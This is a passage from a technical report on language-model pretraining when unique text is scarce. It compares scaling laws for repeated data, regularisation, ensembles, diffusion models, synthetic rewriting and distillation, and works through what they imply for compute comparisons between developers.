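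### When repetition raises the loss

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added a term for overfitting. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the three-term law to the one-pass runs, then used it to predict the loss of the multi-epoch runs as if every repeated token were fresh. The gap between actual and predicted loss grew faster than the number of repeats, and it was wider for larger models and smaller datasets.

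The simplest version of their law has one new constant, P:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P·(R−1)·N/U.

Repeated tokens count as much as fresh ones in the data term, but they also add a penalty to the loss. As training goes on, the data term flattens while the penalty keeps growing, so the loss falls and then rises.

On the repeated runs, this one-constant law explains 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the 2023 discount formula. A version with four new constants explains 99%. On Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs, the one-constant law explains 94%, compared with 84% for the discount formula.

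A law can fit old runs well and still lead to poor choices for new ones. To test this, Lovelace and colleagues used each law to choose the best model size and number of epochs for three combinations of unique text and compute, then trained models with those settings. Lower perplexity is better.

| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | Three-term law, repeats as fresh | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 |
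| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 2023 discount | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 2026 penalty | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | Three-term law, repeats as fresh | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 2023 discount | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 2026 penalty | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | Three-term law, repeats as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
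| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 2023 discount | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 2026 penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The four-constant version of the penalty law led to the lowest loss in all three groups, by 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09 nats compared with the 2023 formula. The last two groups use the same 500 million tokens. Doubling the compute between them raised the loss under either older law, and lowered it only with a much larger model and fewer epochs.

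However, the penalty P is about eight times larger for Lovelace and colleagues' runs (0.023) than for the 2023 runs (0.0029), which used a different architecture, tokeniser and text. The form of the law therefore seems to carry over between experiments better than the size of the penalty does.

### The measured value of a repeated token

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared measured losses before fitting any law. Their main grid has five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, seven training lengths from 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, and five epoch counts (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16), for a total of 175 runs. They asked two questions about each run with more than one epoch.

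To find the value of the repeats, they looked up how many fresh tokens, U_eq, the same model would need to reach the same loss in one pass. The value of a repeated token is then

η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U).

η is 1 if repeated text is as good as fresh text and 0 if it is useless. In one example outside the grid, a 59-million-parameter model made two passes over 25 billion tokens and did as well as it would have on 46.2 billion fresh ones, which gives η = 0.85. The loss curve is so flat at that point that a change in loss of 0.002 bits per byte would move η to as low as 0.63 or as high as 1.12.

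To find the cost, they compared the run with one of the same size and length on entirely fresh text. The excess loss over the whole grid follows a single variable:

ΔL = 0.0203·z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = (R−1)·N/U.

Here N includes the embedding parameters. The variable z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter, the same quantity that Lovelace and colleagues multiply by P. The two groups used different text, optimisers and methods but arrived at nearly the same description of the penalty for repeating data.

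A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to one half at a critical number of epochs,

R_c ≈ 2.7·(D/N)^0.24.

This is between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Model size made little difference within the grid. Because η is an average, the last of these epochs is worth less than half.

A law that only discounts repeated text can't predict a higher loss for a repeated run than for a single pass over the same text. In the direct comparison, however, 21 of the 80 repeated runs for which Chai and Xiong had that single pass ended with a higher loss. A joint fit with an added penalty had a typical error of 3%, compared with 13% for a discount law.

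Studies still disagree on whether repeated text is worth more or less as tokens per parameter increase. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) kept the discount formula but let R\* depend on model size and on unique tokens per parameter. In its fit to models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, R\* falls as either one grows. If this fit extrapolates to larger models, the usual advice to stop at four epochs holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters near the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and larger models should stop sooner. Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend for tokens per parameter, with repeats worth more in longer runs.

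The conflict may come partly from method. Qin and colleagues infer the value of repeats by working backwards from a fitted law. When Chai and Xiong did this with their own runs, small errors in the fit left the inferred values with no consistent trend. Both findings could also be right for the training recipes used, since Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, a common form of regularisation, while Chai and Xiong used none.

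The harm from repeating text depends on more than the number of epochs. When Chai and Xiong repeated each block of text many times in a row, instead of returning to it once per epoch, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Loss also started to rise after fewer epochs when the text was more predictable. After 16 epochs, a model trained on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte above its best loss, while one trained on books was still not getting worse. When only part of the training text was repeated, the harm was about a quarter of what the formula for full repetition predicts. Developers usually repeat a few valued sources and use the rest once, so repetition probably raises their loss by less than the formulas for whole epochs suggest.

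### More epochs or a larger model?

A developer with spare compute but no more fresh text can train for more epochs, build a larger model, or do both. The 2023 and 2026 studies gave opposite advice on this choice.

Muennighoff and colleagues favoured adding epochs over adding parameters. Their scaling law discounts both repeated tokens and surplus parameters, and in their fit the parameters lose value about three times as fast. To test this, they used 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP to train one model at the size given by the ordinary rule and another that was 27% smaller, for more epochs. The smaller model reached a lower loss. By the same reasoning, they argued that Meta's 120-billion-parameter Galactica, which was trained for 4.25 epochs, should have been much smaller.

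Lovelace and colleagues traced this advice to the constants in the 2023 study's basic three-term law, which the study took from DeepMind's runs instead of fitting to its own. With those constants, the law explains only 71% of the variation among the study's 29 one-pass runs, which repeat no data. A refit explains 99%. Under the refitted law, the discount on surplus parameters nearly disappears and the recommendation reverses.

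The smaller model may have done better because the other was too large for the compute budget, whether or not the text repeated. Constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the 2023 runs put the optimal size at that budget, with unlimited fresh text, at about 5.5 billion parameters. The smaller model had about 6.3 billion, while the ordinary rule had recommended 8.7 billion.

A short calculation shows why a penalty in z favours larger models. Since C = 6NUR,

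z = (R−1)·N/U = C/(6U²) − N/U.

When compute and unique text are both fixed, the first part is constant, so every added parameter lowers z. Each repeat does more damage to a larger model, but a larger model also leaves less compute for repeats, and this second effect is stronger.

The first part of the formula, C/(6U²), also measures how short of text a developer is, and it explains much of the disagreement between the studies. In Chai and Xiong's fitted results, extra compute is best spent raising model size and epochs together, each roughly in proportion to the square root of C. With 1 billion unique tokens, the loss stops improving at 297 million parameters, 5.6 epochs and 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP, where C/(6U²) is about 1.7. Up to that point, a developer who ignored the harm from repetition when choosing model size and epochs would raise its loss by only 0.002 bits per byte at most.

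Lovelace and colleagues ran their three tests far beyond that point, at values of 13, 7 and 13. The margins over the 2023 advice were wide in the first and third tests and narrow in the second, as expected if the choice matters more when text is scarcer. So a developer who is slightly short of text can add both epochs and parameters, while one who is far short should build a larger model and repeat the text less.

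The studies also seem to disagree about whether larger models tolerate fewer epochs. Here most of the conflict comes from what each experiment holds fixed. Chai and Xiong ran all three designs:

| Held fixed as models grow | What happens to z | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens (1 billion) | Grows with model size | Best number of epochs falls from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion |
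| Unique tokens per parameter (2.5) | Falls slightly | Best number stays between 3.7 and 4.4 on web text |
| Training tokens per parameter (20), half of them from text seen eight times | Falls slightly | Excess loss is a fifth to a third lower at 1.2 billion parameters than at 45 million |

Other groups that keep the amount of text fixed see the first pattern. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) mixed 100 million tokens of specialised text with general web text, which made up a fifth of each run. When a 520-million-parameter model was trained for the number of passes that suited an 80-million-parameter one, its loss was 0.85 nats higher on medical text and 2.5 nats higher on court decisions than with the best number of passes tested. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) found that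 small models trained on 10 to 100 million tokens reached their lowest loss after 9 to 14 passes, and larger models reached theirs after fewer.

The first row of the table covers two developers who have the same text. The one with the larger model should expect fewer useful passes over it.

A developer can also avoid repetition by training on its text once and enlarging the model, but the gains are limited. As the model grows, the size term in the loss shrinks towards zero while the data term stays fixed. With the 2024 constants, even an infinitely large model would reduce loss by no more than a 56-fold increase in compute along the frontier, starting from the frontier run that uses all the text once. Epoch AI similarly estimates the limit at about two orders of magnitude of compute.

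### Two developers with the same trillion tokens

Suppose a follower with 10^24 FLOP and a leader with 10^25 share the same 1 trillion unique tokens. If they keep their usual model sizes of 96 and 312 billion parameters, the follower trains for 1.7 epochs and the leader for 5.3. The table combines each account of repetition with the 2024 constants. The apparent ratio is again the one the losses imply.

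| Account of repetition | Follower's compute still counting | Leader's compute still counting | Apparent compute ratio | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited fresh text | 100% | 100% | 10 | 0.048 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, R\* = 15 | 99% | 89% | 9.0 | 0.046 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, P = 0.0029 | 99% | 80% | 8.0 | 0.044 |
| Chai and Xiong, half-value rule | 98% | 58% | 5.9 | 0.039 |
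| Qin and colleagues, varying R\* | 83% | 27% | 3.3 | 0.028 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, P = 0.023 | 94% | 20% | 2.2 | 0.018 |

Under the 2023 formula, the follower loses about 1% of its compute to the shared limit on fresh text and the leader loses 11%, which hardly changes the comparison. The half-value rule discounts repeated tokens much more. The leader trains on 17 tokens per parameter, so its critical number is 5.3 epochs, which is exactly how many it trains for. Its 4.3 trillion repeated tokens so count as only 2.2 trillion fresh ones. For the follower, the calculation uses an assumed value of 0.95 fresh tokens per repeated token, which is within the measured range for a second epoch.

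The leader can avoid the worst of these results by changing its model size. In the harshest row, its best choice is to train a 1.7-trillion-parameter model on one pass through the text. It then keeps 38% of its compute, and the apparent lead is about fourfold. That run would have only 0.6 tokens per parameter, a range where the three-term law is unreliable. If both developers adjust in this way, the apparent lead is roughly fourfold to ninefold, depending on the account.

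That range is wide because the models in the example are far larger than those used to fit the 2026 laws. When fitting their law, Lovelace and colleagues trained models of at most 500 million parameters on repeated text, and the largest model in Chai and Xiong's grid has 361 million. The leader's model is more than 600 times larger than either. Even the 2023 study only tested models up to 9 billion parameters.

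Much depends on whether the penalty for a given z shrinks as models grow. In the small models, the reducible loss is often more than 1 nat, so a penalty of 0.03 nats is less than 3% of it. At 10^25 FLOP the reducible loss is only 0.095 nats, and the same penalty is about a third of it. Chai and Xiong's penalty formula, taken literally at this scale, would give the leader a higher loss than the follower if the leader kept its usual model size. In their experiments at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the penalty fell by a fifth to a third over a 27-fold increase in model size. Nobody has measured how it changes over a further increase of a few hundredfold.

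A developer with even more compute gets less from its lead. With 10^26 FLOP and the same trillion tokens, it would train for 16 epochs under the usual split. By the 2023 formula, this repetition is equivalent to losing 36% of the compute, or 32% if the developer switches to a larger model. Its tenfold lead over the developer with 10^25 FLOP is then equivalent to a lead of about sevenfold.

The 2026 results suggest that most of the extra compute would be wasted. If the proportions in Chai and Xiong's grid hold at this scale, the loss stops improving at about 10^25 FLOP, after five to six epochs. With the milder of the two penalties, the best run trains a 680-billion-parameter model for fewer than eight epochs, using about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its frontier-equivalent compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 1.6 times that of the developer with a tenth of the budget. Yang and colleagues derive a similar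 threshold from a simplified mathematical model, in which overfitting can begin to matter once the optimal model has about as many parameters as there are training examples. At 10^26 FLOP, the optimal model has 1 trillion parameters, one for every unique token.

These estimates assume an ordinary training recipe, which the developer could change, and equal access to text. Under those assumptions, a shared data limit narrows the gap that a compute ratio predicts, whichever account is right. With a tenfold compute lead, the leader needs about three times as many passes over the same text, with a model about three times larger, so it loses more to repetition than the follower does. The size of this effect is uncertain, but it is small while the leader makes only two or three passes and could remove most of the gap beyond five or six.

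## Can extra compute make up for missing data?

In the last example, the leader's advantage narrows when both developers have the same trillion tokens, partly because both train in the ordinary way, with one model, standard settings and no text beyond the original. Since 2025, several groups have looked for ways to get a lower loss from a fixed amount of text. Nearly all of these methods use extra compute, which the leader has.

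### Strong regularisation and ensembles

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. They first tuned the usual approach of training for more epochs and using a larger model. Both eventually raised the loss, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one.

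They then changed the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so that a parameter stays large only if the text keeps supporting it. Developers usually set it to about 0.1. The best setting was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion. With weight decay tuned for each size, the loss kept falling as models grew, along the curve

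L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters.

The other change was to train an ensemble, which means training several copies of a model and averaging their predictions. The copies differ only in their random starting parameters and the order in which they see the text. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size.

Kim and colleagues compare asymptotes, the losses that the fitted curves approach as compute goes to infinity. Loss keeps falling as models and ensembles grow, so the result of a comparison at a fixed budget would depend on the budget. Larger single models can have the lower loss at one level of compute and ensembles at another. The asymptote for ensembles of ever larger models is 3.17, while the best ordinary model reached 3.75. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text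 to reach 3.17.

An asymptote shows how much text helps when compute is unlimited, but a leader with ten times the follower's compute still has a limited amount. The table therefore gives the compute needed for the models actually trained in the paper. The first value in the second column is read off the paper's fitted curve for ordinary training, and the others in that column are the paper's own. The compute figures use 6ND and the tuned epoch counts. The last column scales model size up in proportion to the text.

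| Trained on 200 million tokens | Equivalent increase in text | Compute (FLOP) | Compute for 1 trillion tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 300 million parameters, 16 epochs | about 1.6 times | 5.8 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| One model, 1.4 billion parameters, 8 epochs | 2.09 times | 1.3 × 10^19 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| Five models, 1.4 billion parameters each, about 16 epochs | 3.75 times | 1.3 × 10^20 | 3.4 × 10^27 |
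| Asymptote | 5.17 times | unlimited | unlimited |

Even the least compute-intensive of these would take 14 times the compute budget of the leader in the example, and the five-model ensemble would take about seven times as much compute as the largest training run on record. The savings might also shrink with scale. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the savings stay constant, but a trillion tokens is about 600 times what they tested.

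Ensembles also take more compute to serve, since every copy has to process every token. Distillation removes most of that extra compute. The researchers had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the real and generated text. This student model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained on the real text alone. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's gain at an eighth of its size. The ensemble had learned from the same 200 million tokens, so the student gained no outside information.

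The gains carried over when the researchers continued training a larger model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but some of the saving comes from better settings. The 73-billion-token run used an earlier study's settings, and a smaller batch size alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold data saving on 100 million tokens, using an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total.

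### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model learns to predict hidden tokens from the visible tokens on both sides, whereas an ordinary, or autoregressive, model only predicts the next token. Training hides a random share of the tokens in each passage. Since each epoch hides different tokens, the model gets a different prediction task each time a passage is repeated.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 diffusion models with 100 autoregressive models, trained on 25 to 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs. In the discount formula for repeated text, R\* was about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for autoregressive ones. *Diffusion Language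 Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a diffusion model with 500 million unique tokens performed about as well on benchmarks as an autoregressive model with 1.5 billion.

Diffusion models need far more compute to get this benefit. Ni and colleagues estimate that they take over 100 times as much training compute to reach their full potential. If the model takes one step per token, generating text also takes 16 to 4,700 times as much compute, depending on the text's length. Diffusion is at a disadvantage when fresh text is plentiful. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* that, with a single pass over the data, a diffusion model needs two to five times as much text as an autoregressive one at the same compute.

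Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that the compute diffusion training needs to overtake autoregressive training grows as U^2.17, where U is the number of unique tokens. Their formula gives about 5 × 10^19 FLOP for 100 million tokens. Extrapolated to a trillion tokens, it gives about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 40 times the compute of the largest run on record.

### Is the advantage of diffusion just regularisation?

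Both comparisons used autoregressive models with the standard weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had found far too weak for repeated text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens and 257 million parameters:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

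The two losses in the second row are effectively equal, because a diffusion model's figure is an upper bound on its true loss. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also concludes that autoregressive models can match diffusion with enough regularisation, and attributes diffusion's data efficiency mainly to randomly hiding tokens.

Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried hiding tokens from autoregressive models without success, but they kept the weak weight decay. Their autoregressive models came close to diffusion models when trained to predict the text in 16 different orders, so the order of prediction may matter too. Still, a developer short of text can probably get most of the benefit of diffusion by using stronger weight decay, at much lower cost.

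Xu and colleagues then added masking to autoregressive training. At each step, the model predicts the next token twice, once from the original text x and once from a copy x̃ with random tokens hidden. It minimises

L(x) + λ·L(x̃),

where λ sets the weight of the second task. This roughly doubles the compute per step but doesn't change how the finished model generates text. On top of strong weight decay, masking lowered the loss by 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion. With 200 to 400 million unique tokens, it was worth 1.28 to 1.34 times as much text.

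To convert the drop in loss into text, the researchers needed a law for the lowest loss attainable with N parameters and U unique tokens. In their runs, a shortage of text raised the loss more for larger models. The three-term law can't account for this, so they joined its two terms:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

The constant ρ sets how sharply the limiting factor switches between model size and the amount of text. The law has the same form as the one Videau and colleagues proposed for overtraining, but uses unique tokens instead of training tokens. When fitted to runs with up to 300 million tokens, it predicted the losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for the three-term law.

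If a shortage of text hurts larger models more, the leader loses more from a shared limit than the three-term law predicts. It is unclear how much more it loses at a trillion tokens, because the fit doesn't extrapolate that far. The fit's floor E is only 0.306 nats, and at a trillion tokens it predicts a loss of about 1.25 for an infinitely large model. But Kim and colleagues' curves, fitted to text from the same web corpus, level off at 1.89 or higher.

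### When only one source is scarce

Developers rarely run short of every kind of text at once. They might have plenty of English web pages but little German, mathematics or licensed material. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models of 101 to 805 million parameters on mixtures of a scarce source and an abundant one.

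If a fraction h of the training tokens comes from a scarce source with U_s unique tokens, the model sees that source

r = h·D/U_s

times. In the German experiments, loss on German text was lowest when the model saw the scarce text up to 15 to 20 times, far more than the usual advice of four epochs. The abundant text keeps supplying fresh tokens, which limits overfitting. Larger models overfitted after fewer repeats but still reached a lower loss.

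Sedova and colleagues also compared repeating the very best text with accepting slightly worse text. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.33 when the scarce source was the top 10% of a web corpus and 2.80 when it was only the top 1%. Very strict filtering can therefore leave so little text that the shortage raises loss more than the higher quality lowers it.

These results imply that a small private source is more useful than the laws for whole-corpus repetition predict. Fifteen passes over 50 billion tokens of licensed text would supply 750 billion training tokens, or 14% of the leader's 5.3-trillion-token run in the example. However, the experiments measured loss on the scarce kind of text. A licensed medical archive might greatly improve a model's predictions of medical text but hardly change its loss on a public test set.

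### Rephrased and synthetic text

A developer can also use a language model to write more training text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite 164,000 web documents (200 million tokens) up to 32 times each. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on the originals and the rewrites. Its loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41. They estimate that the same improvement would have taken 1.48 times as much original text.

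Joining all versions of a document into one long "megadocument" raised this to 1.64 times. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting generated explanations of how one piece leads to the next raised it to 1.80 times. The gains added to those from ensembles.

Generating the rewrites took roughly ten times the compute needed to train a 300-million-parameter model on the original text for 16 epochs. At an average of 708 tokens each, 32 rewrites of every document come to 3.7 billion tokens, which an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 6 × 10^19 FLOP to write. Llama had also trained on trillions of tokens that the small model never saw, so some of the gain may be knowledge passed on from a stronger model. The researchers argue that this isn't the full explanation, because a student model five times larger gained more from the same rewrites.

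Qin and colleagues found a much less favourable trend. They fitted a ceiling to the value of rewriting: the most fresh text that any number of rewrites can replace, as a multiple of the original. Their fitted constants give these ceilings at 20 unique tokens per parameter:

| Model size | Ceiling for rewriting | Ceiling for plain repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 35 | 14 |
| 600 million | 0.7 | 4.0 |
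| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 0.03 | 1.5 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Qin and colleagues' fit, the ceiling for rewriting is inversely proportional to the amount of original text raised to the power of 1.5, but it rises slowly with model size when the amount of text is fixed. Kim and colleagues kept the text fixed at 200 million tokens, so the fit also predicts that their larger student would gain more. If the fit holds at larger scales, rewriting a trillion tokens would be almost worthless. But it is based on small models, and the rewrites came from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters.

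Rewriting can also help by cleaning up poor text. Qin and colleagues report that in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made training 5 to 10 times faster. The study used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the generator and unfiltered web text as the baseline, so a developer that already filters its text carefully should expect a smaller speedup.

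Text with no human source has done worse. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested artificial data such as nested brackets and the output of simulated grids of cells. Earlier studies had used such data to prepare a model for real text. With extra compute for this preparatory stage, the artificial data helped when the model had 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but the gain had disappeared by 1 billion.

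When artificial data and 100 million real tokens shared a fixed budget of 10^18 FLOP, repeating the real text always gave a lower loss than adding artificial data. But this was an easy test for repetition. The best models had 561 to 708 million parameters, so by the 6ND estimate of training compute, the budget covered only two to three passes over the real text, and text repeated that few times is still worth nearly as much as fresh text.

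### Which developer gains

Methods that limit overfitting help most when a developer repeats its text many times, as the leader does in the example with a shared trillion tokens. Strong weight decay takes almost no extra compute, so both developers can use it, but it helps the follower less because the follower has little overfitting to prevent. Masking and larger ensembles also need spare compute, which further favours the leader.

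It is unclear how much the leader would gain at 10^25 FLOP, because the experiments cover much more severe data shortages. The ratio C/(6U²), which measures a developer's compute relative to its text, is 1.7 for the leader. In the table of Kim and colleagues' results, it is 24 for the model trained with the least compute and about 560 for the five-model ensemble.

A leader's training run with 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP and the same trillion tokens would have the same proportions as their 1.4-billion-parameter model. With ordinary training and the milder penalty for repetition in Lovelace and colleagues' law, the leader's frontier-equivalent compute can't exceed about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If strong weight decay makes the text as useful as 2.09 times as much text, the limit rises to about 4.6 × 10^25. The leader's advantage over a rival with 10^25 FLOP, as implied by the losses, then grows from 1.6-fold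 to almost sixfold, compared with a 34-fold difference in budgets. This probably overstates the change, since the rival would also gain something from stronger weight decay. Extra compute can therefore restore part of the lead that a shared data limit removes, if results from a few hundred million tokens hold for a trillion.

### Unequal access to text

Developers don't all have the same text. A company that runs a social network, a search engine or a popular chatbot has material that others can't collect, and a rich company can pay publishers for licences. In the table, one developer from the original example has a second trillion tokens of equally good private text. The table uses the two fitted values of the repetition penalty P and the usual model sizes.

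| Who has the extra trillion tokens | Apparent compute ratio, P = 0.0029 | Apparent compute ratio, P = 0.023 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Leader | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| Follower | 8.0 | 2.0 |

The same text helps the leader far more, because the follower hardly needs to repeat the text it already has. With the harsher penalty, private text restores most of the tenfold lead. Private text helps a follower mainly if it is better than public text or is the kind its users need.

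A follower may have less compute than a leader but more private text, for example if the follower belongs to a large internet company and the leader started as a research laboratory. Only part of the text in chatbot logs is new human text. OpenAI's models generate 100 billion tokens a day, for example, but only what users write adds new human text. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's own output can improve a new model of the same size, but their 2026 study found no further gain from this once they combined many such models in an ensemble.

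## How far can a model trained by a stronger one beat the curve?

Unlike a wrong split between model size and data, overtraining or repeated text, distillation can put a developer below the frontier, because 6ND leaves out the teacher's compute. In their ensemble experiments, Kim and colleagues trained the teachers only on the student's own text. More often, the teacher is a larger model trained on far more text.

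### What the teacher adds to each token

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She poured herself a cup of tea". At the last word, ordinary training tells the student only that the next token was "tea". The update raises the probability of "tea" and lowers all the others, including "coffee", which would have fitted almost as well. A teacher that reads the same words assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 45% to "tea", 40% to "coffee" and 3% to "water". The student's loss at this position becomes

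−Σ p_T(a)·ln p_S(a),

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities and the sum runs over every token a. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Each training step changes the student's score for a token in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the rest, so the student has to see many similar sentences before these changes average out to the right probabilities. A good teacher supplies those probabilities directly as targets. But the teacher's own errors don't average out, however long the student trains.

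Developers can combine the two signals by giving the teacher's probabilities a weight λ and the actual next token a weight 1 − λ. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found that the student's loss hardly changed for λ above 0.5, except with weak teachers, where giving the actual next token more weight worked better. *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2026) tested whether the student should also imitate the teacher's internal states and found no reliable gain at equal compute.

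Storing the teacher's full probabilities would take about 260 petabytes for 2 trillion tokens, or about 129 kilobytes per position, with the 32,168-token vocabulary that Busbridge and colleagues used. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens raised the student's loss by 0.11 nats, but giving the actual next token a weight of 0.3 removed nearly all of that increase.

### A scaling law for students

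Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the students while holding the teachers fixed, then the reverse, and fitted a law to 697 distillation runs. Teachers of different sizes and training lengths produced equally good students if their own losses were equal. The law therefore needs only one fact about the teacher, its loss L_T:

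L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀)·[1 + (L_T/(d₁·L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁·f₁)·(A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′.

L_S is the student's loss on real text, N_S its size and D_S the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other symbols are fitted constants.

The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus an imitation error. The last bracket reduces this error as the student gets larger or trains longer. The two factors before it increase the error as the teacher improves, both in absolute terms and relative to what the student could learn alone. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term but increases the imitation error.

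The researchers got L̃_S by fitting a law to 73 ordinary runs. The law has the form that Videau and colleagues later used for overtraining, with an exponent applied to the size and data terms together. The published constants predict a loss of 2.42 for a 546-million-parameter student with a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher if both train on 20 tokens per parameter. One of the paper's experiments with models of these sizes measured the same loss. Ordinary training would give about 2.51.

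Both laws are accurate to about 1%, or 0.02 nats at a loss of 1.9 nats, which is as large as some of the gains from distillation. The estimates below are also rough because they extrapolate to larger models and better teachers than the experiments covered.

### The capacity gap

Because the two terms move in opposite directions, each student has a best teacher, and a teacher stronger than that makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The table applies the distillation law to a student with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, which would reach a loss of 1.901 without a teacher. The second column gives the training compute a compute-optimal teacher would need under the paper's law for ordinary training.

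| Teacher's loss | Teacher's training compute (FLOP) | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 3 × 10^22 | 1.930 |
| 1.80 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1.891 |
| 1.74 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.884 |
| 1.65 | 4 × 10^24 | 1.888 |
| 1.55 | 7 × 10^25 | 1.901 |
| 1.50 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.910 |

The teacher in the third row, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, is close to the best one for this student. A teacher from a run close to the largest on record would hurt the student more than help it, if the law holds at that scale.

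Busbridge and colleagues explain the gap with a simplified mathematical model. The function to learn is a sum of components, of which the teacher can represent the first m and the student the first n. Both have a limit on the total size of their coefficients. While m is below n, a better teacher makes a better student. Once m exceeds n, the teacher uses part of its limit on components that the student can't represent. This can make its coefficients for the shared components too small, and the student then copies them. Real language models have no such explicit limit, but the experiments show a similar pattern, with the mismatch between the student's and teacher's probabilities growing as the teacher improves.

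Whether a teacher is too strong for its student depends on how many tokens the teacher trained on as well as its size. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, paired a student of 1.7 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens with 24 teachers, and chose the best λ for each. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the student's gain in average benchmark accuracy was largest, at 4.3%, when the teacher had trained on 30 billion tokens, and fell to 2.8% when it had trained on 300 billion. A teacher of the student's own size, trained on 300 billion tokens, also gave a 4.3% gain.

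These results limit the claim that only the teacher's loss matters. On held-out text from the training corpus, Lu and Liu found, as Busbridge and colleagues did, that at a high λ the teacher's loss predicted the student's gain whatever the teacher's size. But on 11 other collections of text, smaller teachers trained for longer did better than larger teachers with lower losses. The law therefore predicts loss on text like the training corpus better than it predicts general ability.

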